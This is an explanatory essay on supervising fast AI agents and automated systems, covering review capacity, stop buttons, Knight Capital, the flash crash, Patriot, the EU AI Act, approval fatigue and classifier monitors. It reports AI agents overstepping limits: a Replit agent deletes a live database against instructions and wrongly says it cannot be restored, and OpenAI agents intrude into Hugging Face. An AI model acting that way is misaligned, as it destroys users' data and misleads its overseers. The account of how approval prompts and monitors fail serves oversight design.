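Even a single agent can act faster than its supervisor can review. Suppose an agent changes a customer record every 4 seconds, and its supervisor needs 20 seconds of *review time* to understand each change well enough to judge it. In an hour the agent makes 900 changes and she reviews 180, a fifth of them. If the agent waits for her approval each time, a change takes 24 seconds instead of 4, so the job takes six times as long.

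In a *throughput failure*, actions arrive faster than people can review them. In a *latency failure*, an action does its harm before a person could finish reviewing it, even if that person has nothing else to do. For example, a supervisor has plenty of time to read every e-mail from an agent that sends one an hour. But if an e-mail contains another customer's bank details, she can't undo the harm once the recipient has read them.

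With $n$ reviewers, a throughput failure occurs when

$$\lambda r > n$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of actions per second and $r$ is the review time in seconds. In the example, $\lambda r$ is 0.25 × 20, or 5, so one reviewer is far too few. A latency failure occurs when

$$t_{\text{notice}} + r + t_{\text{act}} > B$$

where $t_{\text{notice}}$ is the time she takes to notice the action, $t_{\text{act}}$ is the time she takes to stop or correct it, and $B$ is the *time budget*. The time budget runs from the first moment anyone could notice a problem to the moment when nobody can prevent its harm any longer.

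| What the agent does | Actions per hour | Time budget | Failure with one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes e-mails that go out the next morning | 1 | Hours | None |
| Merges records that take effect at midnight | 900 | Hours | Throughput |
| Sends e-mails at once | 1 | Almost none | Latency |
| Sends e-mails at once | 900 | Almost none | Both |

Requiring approval would prevent the latency failure in the third row, because no e-mail would go out before the supervisor had read it. It would not help where waiting is dangerous, as when a car has to brake.

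The same software action can leave a person more or less time to catch a mistake, depending on what happens afterward. If a deleted file stays in a recycle bin for 30 days, the user has 30 days to notice. If the command erases the file permanently, she has only the time between seeing the command and its running. If an agent wrongly merges the records of two customers called J. Silva, the merge may be easy to undo until someone uses the record. If invoices go out in five minutes, she has five minutes to catch the error.

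### The argument from speed

These quantities lead to a simple argument against relying on live review:

1. A person needs some minimum time to review an action.
2. Some systems act at a faster rate than that allows, or do harm within a shorter time.
3. So if a person must review every action of such a system as it happens, either the system slows to human speed or some actions go ahead unreviewed.

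The argument is sound if "review" means that a person judges each action separately. The easiest way to resist it is to have her approve a rule instead, but this leaves the individual actions unreviewed. She might spend two minutes approving the rule "merge two records if the e-mail address and date of birth match", and the agent could then make 900 merges that she hasn't checked. A merge could follow the rule and still be wrong if a clerk once typed the wrong date of birth.

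She could also read faster, but only up to a point. If she answered every 4 seconds, she would keep up with the agent but no longer understand the changes well enough to judge them. The number of approvals would look perfect even though she still couldn't properly review changes as fast as the agent made them.

Not every job requires a person to review every action. Many of an agent's actions, such as searching files, usually change nothing. If ten actions take 40 seconds and each review takes 20, reviewing one of the ten makes the job take one and a half times as long, while reviewing all ten makes it take six times as long. But someone has to decide beforehand which actions need review, and a command that looks harmless can have serious effects.

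Slowing the system to human speed may also be acceptable. Reviewing 900 merges takes the supervisor five hours. If making them by hand would take a minute each, or fifteen hours in total, she still saves ten hours. The loss is much greater where speed is the reason for using the machine, as in missile defence.

People cannot review a fast system's actions in real time, but they can still decide beforehand what it may do, arrange for it to stop by itself, or repair its mistakes later. Each of these methods helps with a different part of the problem.

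| Reply | Effect on a throughput failure | Effect on a latency failure |
|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | Removes it if there are enough of them | Shortens the wait for a reviewer, but not the review |
| Sampling | Finds frequent or repeated errors | Does not prevent the harm from a single action |
| Reversible actions | Leave the backlog, but allow later repair | Lengthen the time budget |
| Delays before actions take effect | Leave the backlog | Lengthen the time budget |
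| Limits set in advance | Reduce the number of actions to review | Block foreseen harms immediately |
| Automatic stops | Limit the number of unreviewed actions | Limit further harm |

### More reviewers and samples

Five reviewers could just keep pace with the agent in the example if the work arrived perfectly evenly. As with any queue near capacity, small irregularities would make them fall behind, so the employer would need at least six people to supervise one program. With six, each reviewer would see only a sixth of the changes and lose the advantage of seeing the whole job.

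Adding reviewers can't stop an e-mail that does harm two seconds after the agent writes it, because six people reading it together still need about 20 seconds.

A single reviewer can instead check a random fifth of the changes. How well this works depends on the pattern of errors. If a fault makes every merge wrong, the chance that her sample misses the first ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. The agent makes ten merges in 40 seconds, so her sample will probably include a wrong merge within a minute. If errors occur independently in 1% of merges, she will check on average one wrong merge for every 500 the agent makes, or about one every 33 minutes, and miss four others.

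Reviewing a random 20% of a system's actions is a good way to detect that the system is broken and to estimate its error rate. However, it is a poor defence against a rare action that does great harm, because there is an 80% chance that the reviewer won't select that action.

### Reversible actions and delays

If an agent works on a copy of the database, its supervisor has hours rather than seconds to inspect the copy before anyone uses it. But the agent still makes 900 changes an hour, and if she reviews 180 an hour, she will never catch up. Being able to reverse changes helps her keep up only if she can leave many of them unreviewed and repair the few that turn out badly.

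A delay works in a similar way. Suppose each change takes effect after a minute unless the supervisor cancels it. She can stop any change she examines, but she can still examine only three of the fifteen that arrive each minute. The agent keeps its speed if it can prepare other changes while it waits. If each step depends on the result of the last, it makes one change every 64 seconds, which is sixteen times slower.

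### Limits and automatic stops

A supervisor who sets limits in advance can decide on them without hurrying. For example, the supervisor could let the agent change addresses but not delete records, or allow it at most twenty deletions a day. The software can check such a rule in far less than a second. In an international consensus report on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list ten principles for managing agents, including "least privilege", which means giving an agent access only to what it needs for its job.

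Limits block only the harms that somebody foresaw well enough to describe. A limit of twenty deletions, for example, could still let an agent delete the records of a company's twenty largest customers. The limit also has to be part of the system that carries out the action, because an agent may not follow a rule that exists only in its instructions.

An automatic stop halts the system when a measurement crosses a threshold. If a fault repeats, the harm done before it ends is roughly

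$$H = \lambda h\,(t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{stop}})$$

where $\lambda$ is now the number of wrong actions per second, $h$ is the harm from each, and the times are those needed to detect the fault and to stop the system. Suppose every merge is wrong and each takes 20 minutes to repair. If a person notices after ten minutes and takes another minute to stop the agent, it will have made 165 wrong merges, which take 55 hours to repair. If the software stops the agent after 20 seconds, it will have made five, and the repairs take an hour and forty minutes.

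Like any alarm, an automatic stop trades missed errors against false alarms. If its threshold is low, it will often halt good work, and people may then switch it off. It also needs something measurable to respond to, such as a sudden rise in merges of records with different birth dates. A second program could instead judge the agent's actions at machine speed, though someone would have to check that program too.

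### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its trading software. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the fault lasted about 45 minutes. (Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.)

The software, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It still contained code for a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function had counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere and did not retest the old function.

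In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch for the old function. A technician did not copy the code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work. When the market opened on 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server activated the old function, which kept sending orders without counting completed trades. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 1,500 a second.

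No one could have reviewed each trade at that rate, but nobody needed to, because the same error was repeating. Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, yet it still took them 45 minutes to stop the error. The monitoring program gave no automatic alerts, did not show the limits it was supposed to help enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The positions were in an account that mixed trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from.

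Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders on those servers then activated the old function too.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to any automatic control. By the end, the router had bought about $3.5 billion of stock and sold short about $3.15 billion. If these positions had grown at a steady rate, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. A person could not have enforced the limit that quickly, but software could have checked it before each order. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

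The SEC also found that Knight's staff had enough time to prevent the loss. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that named the router and described an error with the old function. The market opened at 9:30, so they had almost an hour and a half to act before the first bad trade. But Knight had not designed those e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. A second technician could also have found the missing code days earlier by checking the installation.

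Knight is a weaker example than it seems of a system too fast for people to supervise. The router was much too fast for anyone to review each trade, but people had time to notice the fault before trading began and saw its effects as soon as trading started. They lacked an automatic limit and a clear instruction to disconnect first and investigate afterwards.

### The flash crash, 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. The SEC and the staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission wrote the official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. Can Turtles Fly's 2010 blog post *Flash Crash report released* reproduces much of the official summary.

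At 2:32 p.m., a large investment company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. It finished in 20 minutes. In the company's last sale on this scale, which combined manual trading with several programs, the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

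High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first contracts and soon began reselling them. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. The official timeline shows how quickly the decline accelerated:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | The selling program starts |
| 2:41:00 to 2:44:59 | The price of the E-Mini falls by about 3% |
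| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency firms trade over 27,000 contracts but buy only about 200 more than they sell, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and prices stabilise |
| About 2:51 | The selling program finishes |

The pause lasted five seconds, which is too short for a person to find out why a market is falling. CME Group, which runs the exchange, reported that the price reopened slightly higher, at 1056.75, and reached 1097 within three minutes. The pause probably worked because it gave buyers time to place orders while the selling stopped. It worked without anyone identifying the cause, since the program kept selling for more than five minutes as prices rose.

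The timing is good evidence that the pause helped, though prices might have recovered without it. The regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well that day. But the committee warned that five seconds might be too short if a major news event moved the market, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

Other automatic stops contributed to a second crisis. Many firms that normally offered to buy and sell individual shares had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price change so that people could assess the situation. These people had to consider whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a disaster they had not yet heard about. Many firms then withdrew from the market or offered to trade less. Some traded by hand but could handle only some of the shares they usually traded, because trading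 volume had risen almost tenfold.

With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny. A pause can protect the firm that uses it but harm everyone else if many firms pause at once. Designers of an automatic stop therefore have to consider what the rest of the system will do without the part that stops.

By about three o'clock most prices had returned to normal. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels. Their authority to reverse trades gave them several more hours to correct the worst ones, but the trades of people who had sold at a 30% loss stood.

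### Patriot, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed the first, a British Tornado returning to base. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) records that the Patriot missile crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. That is much longer than the few seconds drivers usually need to take over from an automated car. But the crew lacked the information they needed to judge the system's classification of the aircraft.

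The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a limited view of the airspace around them. The aircraft did not answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because of a power failure that its own crew couldn't see. The codes for another version of the signal had not been loaded at the battery. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because the designers had based them on weapons from around the world.

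The ministry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, since the aircraft's flight path was changing. But if it had really been a missile, waiting would have been dangerous. Delaying an action helps when people need more time to review it and the action can safely wait, but here a wrong decision either to fire or to wait could have killed people within a minute.

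A human did approve the launch, since the Patriot crew fired the missile themselves. But Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report, Hawley (2007) found that the crews' job had gradually changed from operating the system to supervising it, while their training still emphasised routine drills. Earlier tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the training did not cover this. Hawley cautions against putting much of the blame on the crews.

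The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, noted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system. If dozens of missiles arrived together, a crew approving each shot could not keep up. But in 30 days the Patriot batteries engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. Crews therefore had little need for automation to keep up, and with so many friendly flights, classification errors were more likely to matter. Mistaking even one mission in 10,000 for a missile would have produced about four false targets.

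Two of the eleven engagements by US Patriot batteries were against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, with changes to the software, displays and training. Patriot already has semi-automatic and automatic modes, as Hawley later wrote for the think tank CNAS (2017). The Tornado case suggests that giving the battery crew the final decision is not enough if they cannot find out within a minute whether the computer is right.

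### Coding agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

A coding agent can cause damage with a single command before a person has time to review it. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from Replit had deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. He had told the agent to make no changes without permission, but the database carried out the command because it was valid.

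Reviewing the command after it ran could not have prevented the deletion. Lemkin's instruction was not a limit in the sense used above, because the agent still had access to the live data. The agent told him that he could not restore the database, but he did, so the time budget for preventing permanent loss was longer than it first seemed. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. This would keep an agent's mistakes in the test database from affecting customers, however quickly it made them.

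Supervisors can also take so long to detect a problem that the speed of a single review hardly matters. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, nine days after the intrusion began.

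METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At 20 seconds each, one person would have needed almost 390 hours to review them, so a small team could not have read everything live. But the intrusion lasted days, so an effective alarm in the first hour could have left OpenAI time to stop most of it. No such alarm led the company to its own agents until the intrusion was over.

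### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems it classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them during use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, including the amendments of July 2026.

Under *Article 14*, the people assigned to this task must, where appropriate and proportionate, be able to:

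- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for signs of trouble
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state"

The article does not generally require a person to approve each action. But if a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This doubles the reviewing work for each match, so a police force that used such a system on a large crowd could get matches faster than its reviewers can confirm them.

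These duties do not apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to listed uses such as hiring and education, and the later one to AI in certain products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Many agents will remain outside Article 14 even then, since acting autonomously does not by itself make an agent high-risk. Article 14 would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but probably not one that tidies a customer database. The Act excludes military systems such as Patriot and does not list share trading as a high-risk use. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to agents, which are meant to work largely on their own.

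A stop button has limited value when harm becomes permanent before a supervisor can detect the problem. Suppose an agent merging customer records makes a wrong merge every 4 seconds, and each one does permanent harm after 2 seconds. If the supervisor takes 30 seconds to notice and 5 more to press the button, she stops the agent after nine wrong merges. She can't save those nine customers, but she prevents the rest of the 900 wrong merges the agent would make in an hour. The button would prevent nothing if the harm came from one command that deleted the whole database.

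A stop button is most useful against harm that continues or repeats. If Knight Capital's staff had disconnected the router after one minute, they would have faced about $150 million of unwanted positions instead of $6.65 billion, assuming the positions grew steadily. But they would have needed to know to disconnect it before they understood the fault.

The requirement for a safe state makes a stop button harder to design. Halting an agent partway through a database change may leave some records in the old format and others in the new. A car that stops by itself in the fast lane of a motorway is also unsafe. The provider has to decide beforehand what the system should finish, undo or hand over when someone presses the button, because that person will have no time to work it out.

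Recital 73 in the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, does more to address the latency problem. It calls for built-in constraints, where appropriate, that the system cannot override. Such a constraint could block the deletion of a live database before it starts. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create separate duties, so how far Article 14 requires these constraints will depend on what regulators and courts consider effective oversight. A provider whose system can do irreversible harm in two seconds would struggle to argue that a stop button alone is enough.

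## Asking people to approve an AI agent's actions

Unlike a stop button, which helps only after an agent has begun to act, an approval prompt comes before the action. It can therefore prevent even irreversible harm, but only if the person can tell a harmful action from a harmless one and makes the effort to check.

### How an approval prompt works

An agent passes each command to a program that, before running it, checks it against rules that allow some actions and forbid others. If no rule covers the action, the program shows the user a prompt. She can allow the action once, allow all similar actions from then on, or refuse. If she refuses, the agent tries something else or asks her what to do.

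In its manual mode, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. It can read files in its working folder without asking.

Each prompt halts the agent and interrupts the user if she is busy with something else. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent sends 100 prompts in a day, and its user takes 5 seconds to answer each one and 15 seconds to get back into her own work. The prompts take about 33 minutes of her time, three-quarters of which she spends getting back into her work. If she also takes a minute on average to notice each prompt, the agent is idle for about an hour and 48 minutes.

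Answering approval prompts faster saves little time. If a reviewer who gets 100 prompts a day spends 2 seconds on each instead of 5, she saves five minutes a day but has less than half as long to read each one.

Even a careful reviewer may not be able to judge a request from the prompt alone. Suppose the agent asks to merge customer records 4417 and 9032, both for a J. Silva. The prompt shows the command, but the reviewer would have to open both records to find out whether they describe the same person. If she approves without opening them, the cause may be a lack of information as well as inattention.

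### What a high approval rate shows

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to scrutinize requests less and less after approving many routine ones. It resembles alarm fatigue but is harder to see in the records. A nurse who ignores an alarm leaves it unanswered, whereas a user who doesn't read a prompt still clicks "approve", and the log looks the same as if she had read it.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the August post, Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably safe and routine, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex.

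The approval rate alone can't show whether users are reviewing requests carefully. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 requests deserve refusal. A user who judges every request correctly will approve 97% of them, and so will a user who reads nothing and refuses 30 at random, but the second user will catch only about one of the 30 bad requests. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because the agents may have started making better requests.

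People's settings give clearer evidence that they find prompts a burden. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off altogether.

### A test with planted commands

The simplest way to test whether people read approval prompts is to plant requests known to be dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran if they did.

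Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic also tested a *classifier*, a second AI model that reviews an agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

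| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed the commands that the classifier allowed, the two together would have stopped 943, only 6 more than the classifier alone. The testers also helped least where the classifier failed, refusing 5% of the commands it allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

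Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this drop, but so could other causes. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. If the testers who clicked through prompts fastest were also the most likely to reach 50, the later group would have contained more careless people from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. Someone who has just seen 50 harmless requests also has some reason to expect another harmless one, like an operator who has learned that most alarms are false.

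Fatigue can't explain most of the failure, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Either they were not reading the commands from the start, did not recognise the danger, or saw no reason to care about a test project.

The last possibility is the study's main weakness. A developer whose own customer database was at risk might read more carefully than someone paid to finish a coding exercise. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual, and the commands were clearly dangerous. The study is good evidence that a prompt by itself doesn't make people check, but the 13.6% figure may not hold for people working on their own code.

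Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, and it published the study in the post announcing that the classifier would replace manual approval as the default for many customers. The comparison counts only dangerous commands and leaves out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

In March, Anthropic reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for its own staff. But it missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had tried to do something dangerous that its user hadn't authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, but the March result is a useful check on the 89% because those 52 actions came from real work.

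### Why asking about everything may be less safe

If people become less reliable with each request, an agent that asks more often could end up doing more harm. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. A program called a *guard* gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold run immediately, and the guard sends the rest to a human reviewer. Her reliability, which is the probability that she stops a dangerous action, is

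$$r(\ell) = \max\left(r_{\min},\; 1 - s \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\right)$$

where $\ell$ is the number of requests she has reviewed, $C$ is the number she can review before tiring, $s$ is the reliability she loses with each further review, and $r_{\min}$ is the lowest level she can reach. Turan sets $s$ at 0.02 and $r_{\min}$ at 0.2. If $C$ is 25, she makes no mistakes in her first 25 reviews. By the 45th she stops 60% of dangerous actions, and from the 65th onwards only 20%.

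A dangerous action can get through because the guard lets it run or because the tired reviewer approves it. Lowering the guard's threshold makes the guard less likely to let a dangerous action run, but makes the reviewer more likely to approve one. Turan tried different thresholds on 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. With $C$ at 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. When the reviewer was sent every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through.

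These percentages don't measure how often real reviewers fail, because Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study that fits the curve to data from people. The curve also leaves out recovery, so a lunch break does not reduce a reviewer's fatigue.

Asking the reviewer less often helps only if the guard can tell which requests to leave out. Even the most exhausted reviewer in the model stops one dangerous action in five, so showing her a dangerous action is always better than letting it run. Harmless requests make her less effective because they tire her before the dangerous ones arrive. If the guard picked actions at random, sending her everything would be the safest policy.

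Anthropic's testers also became less reliable as they saw more prompts, but even at the start they were far less reliable than the perfect reviewer in Turan's model. If people refuse only 17% of dangerous commands when they are fresh, preventing fatigue will help much less than it does in that model.

### When developers want an agent to ask

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

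Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions carefully. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, and the difference was not statistically reliable. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to often approve actions without close review (70%) than those who knew of none (43%).

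The survey can't explain this association. Developers who use agents heavily may hear of more incidents and face more prompts, although the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Some developers may rely on watching instead, since 57% said they monitored the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Approving a familiar, harmless action without close review can also be sensible, and the researchers don't treat it as a mistake. They had only self-reported habits to work from, and they leave it to others to test the hypothesis that scrutiny falls as requests accumulate.

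Developers still want agents to consult them. In the same survey, 65% wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when its instructions were ambiguous. They most often stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky command. Prompts about single commands are therefore poorly suited to catching the problems developers correct most often.

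A smaller survey supports this. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) asked 21 experienced users of coding agents when they wanted an agent to check in. Eleven preferred key milestones, and another two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. The paper also cites a study of 48 people in which 81% preferred checkpoints along the way to confirming everything at the end. A schedule that people like could still let serious errors through. Milestones are convenient times for the user to check, but an agent may delete the wrong folder well before reaching one.

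### Fewer prompts

The simplest remedy for approval fatigue is to ask less often. If the agent in the earlier example sent 20 prompts a day instead of 100, its user would save almost 27 minutes. She might also read the remaining prompts more carefully, but Anthropic's study suggests the benefit would be limited. Even if the number of prompts caused the entire decline in refusals over a session, people who kept refusing at their early rate would refuse only 17% of dangerous commands, up from 5%.

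Users often decide which approval prompts to drop as they appear, by telling the agent not to ask again about a certain kind of command. This is convenient when the command is harmless, but the permission still applies when the agent later uses the same kind of command on something important.

Shukla and colleagues built Hedwig, an experimental coding agent that learns when to ask a developer for approval. It records which actions the developer approves, refuses or corrects, and uses this history to estimate whether a new action needs a check-in. For example, it asks less often about a file after the developer approves several changes to it, and more often after several refusals.

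The test of Hedwig used invented histories for a cautious and a permissive developer, and a language model judged which of eleven file operations needed a check-in. For the cautious developer, Hedwig asked six times and covered all four operations that needed one. Claude Code, which had the same preferences written out as rules, asked twice and missed two of the four. For the permissive developer, no check-in was needed, but Hedwig asked four times and Claude Code never did. No real developers took part, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would have read the extra questions or been annoyed by them.

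A system that learns from approvals can't directly distinguish careful approvals from careless ones. In the test, a history with at least 90% approvals led Hedwig to request approval less often. A Claude Code user with the average approval rate of 97% would pass that mark whether or not she reads the prompts. However, Hedwig also records how carefully developers review changes and has fixed limits that approvals can't loosen, both of which reduce the danger from careless approvals.

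### Risk tiers

Designers can sort actions by how much harm they could do instead of learning from each user. Wu and colleagues recommend letting low-risk actions proceed, asking about risky ones, and forbidding some. Forbidding an action requires no human attention, so it works equally well when the user is tired.

Anthropic described a similar arrangement in March. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching text, run freely. Edits to files inside the project also run freely, because developers can inspect and undo them later with version control software. Other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to the classifier unless the user has already allowed them with a narrow rule.

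An action's type is only a rough guide to the harm it can do. Deleting a file is trivial in a scratch folder but disastrous in a live database, so a good tier system has to account for where the action happens. People also disagree about what is risky. Turan had language models play three reviewers with different attitudes and label the same 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than the simulated ones, but a company setting tiers must still choose how much risk it accepts.

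An approval system probably shouldn't leave each developer to decide how much freedom an agent gets. Wu and colleagues asked how much freedom developers gave their agents in eleven kinds of work, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2%. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, so approval prompts may be least effective for the agents with the most freedom.

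For the requests that remain, the prompt could show what the action will change. In the J. Silva example, it could display the two records side by side and highlight the differing addresses. Developers in the survey who inspected *diffs* (line-by-line displays of changes) less often approved several sensitive types of action without close review. These developers may have been more careful to begin with, so Wu and colleagues propose testing whether such previews improve decisions.

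### Approving the plan

An agent can also describe what it intends to do and ask for approval once, before it starts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual requests, and takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more.

That may be true, but a plan also gives people more to object to. Suppose a plan has 16 steps, and there is an independent 3% chance that the user would reject each one. The chance that she would find at least one unacceptable step is

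$$1 - 0.97^{16} \approx 0.39$$

so the two rejection rates could differ this much even if she read plans and individual requests with equal care. Rejecting a plan may also mean asking for an improvement, not preventing harm. To compare attention directly, researchers would have to plant the same error in plans and in single requests.

There are better reasons to favour plans. The faults that developers most often correct, such as a misunderstood task or an excessive change, are easier to see in a plan than in individual commands. Plans also fit the way people already divide the work. Anthropic's research on how people use Claude Code found that users decide what to build and the agent decides how. Finally, approving plans takes less time. If the day's 100 prompts belonged to five jobs, and the user took three minutes to read each plan and 15 seconds to resume her own work, she would spend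 about 16 minutes on approvals instead of 33.

But a person can read a plan carefully and still defer to the agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The analysts made four decisions about method. For each decision, the researchers randomly picked an option for the agent to favour, and the analysts chose it 86% of the time.

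*Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, describes analysts choosing between two reasonable options after hearing from an AI agent instructed to argue for one of them without misrepresenting the data. If the agent had had no influence, the analysts would have chosen its option about half the time. Those who had stated a preference before hearing its arguments switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed. Recording one's own judgement first, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, may therefore protect against the agent's influence only partly if the agent can argue back.

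In the trial, the effect was smaller on the analysts' final recommendation about a fictional farm advice programme. When the agent favoured expanding the programme to every farm, 54% of analysts recommended this, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. Following the agent was never an error, so the trial doesn't show that experts approve bad plans. An ordinary agent may also argue less persistently than one instructed to take a side.

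Approving a plan, like approving a rule in advance, leaves the individual actions unreviewed. A user might approve "remove duplicate customers" without knowing that the agent will permanently erase the old records. Plan approval helps settle the goal and the method, but dangerous steps still need limits or another check.

### Automatic review

In Claude Code's *auto mode*, the classifier in Anthropic's study checks actions in place of the person. It compares each action with the user's requests and with a list of things to block, such as mass deletions or sending internal data outside the company. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

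The March version worked in two stages. In the first, a quick yes-or-no check wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones from real work. In the second, the same model checked the flagged actions again, using step-by-step reasoning. This cut false alarms to 0.4% but, in the usual trade-off, raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. People still have an advantage in judging consent, because only the user knows for certain what she meant.

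False alarms do less damage here than in a hospital, because when the classifier blocks a harmless action, the agent usually finds another way within a few moments and the user keeps working. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, only about one block in six would be correct at the March error rates. A person who received these blocks as alarms might soon stop responding.

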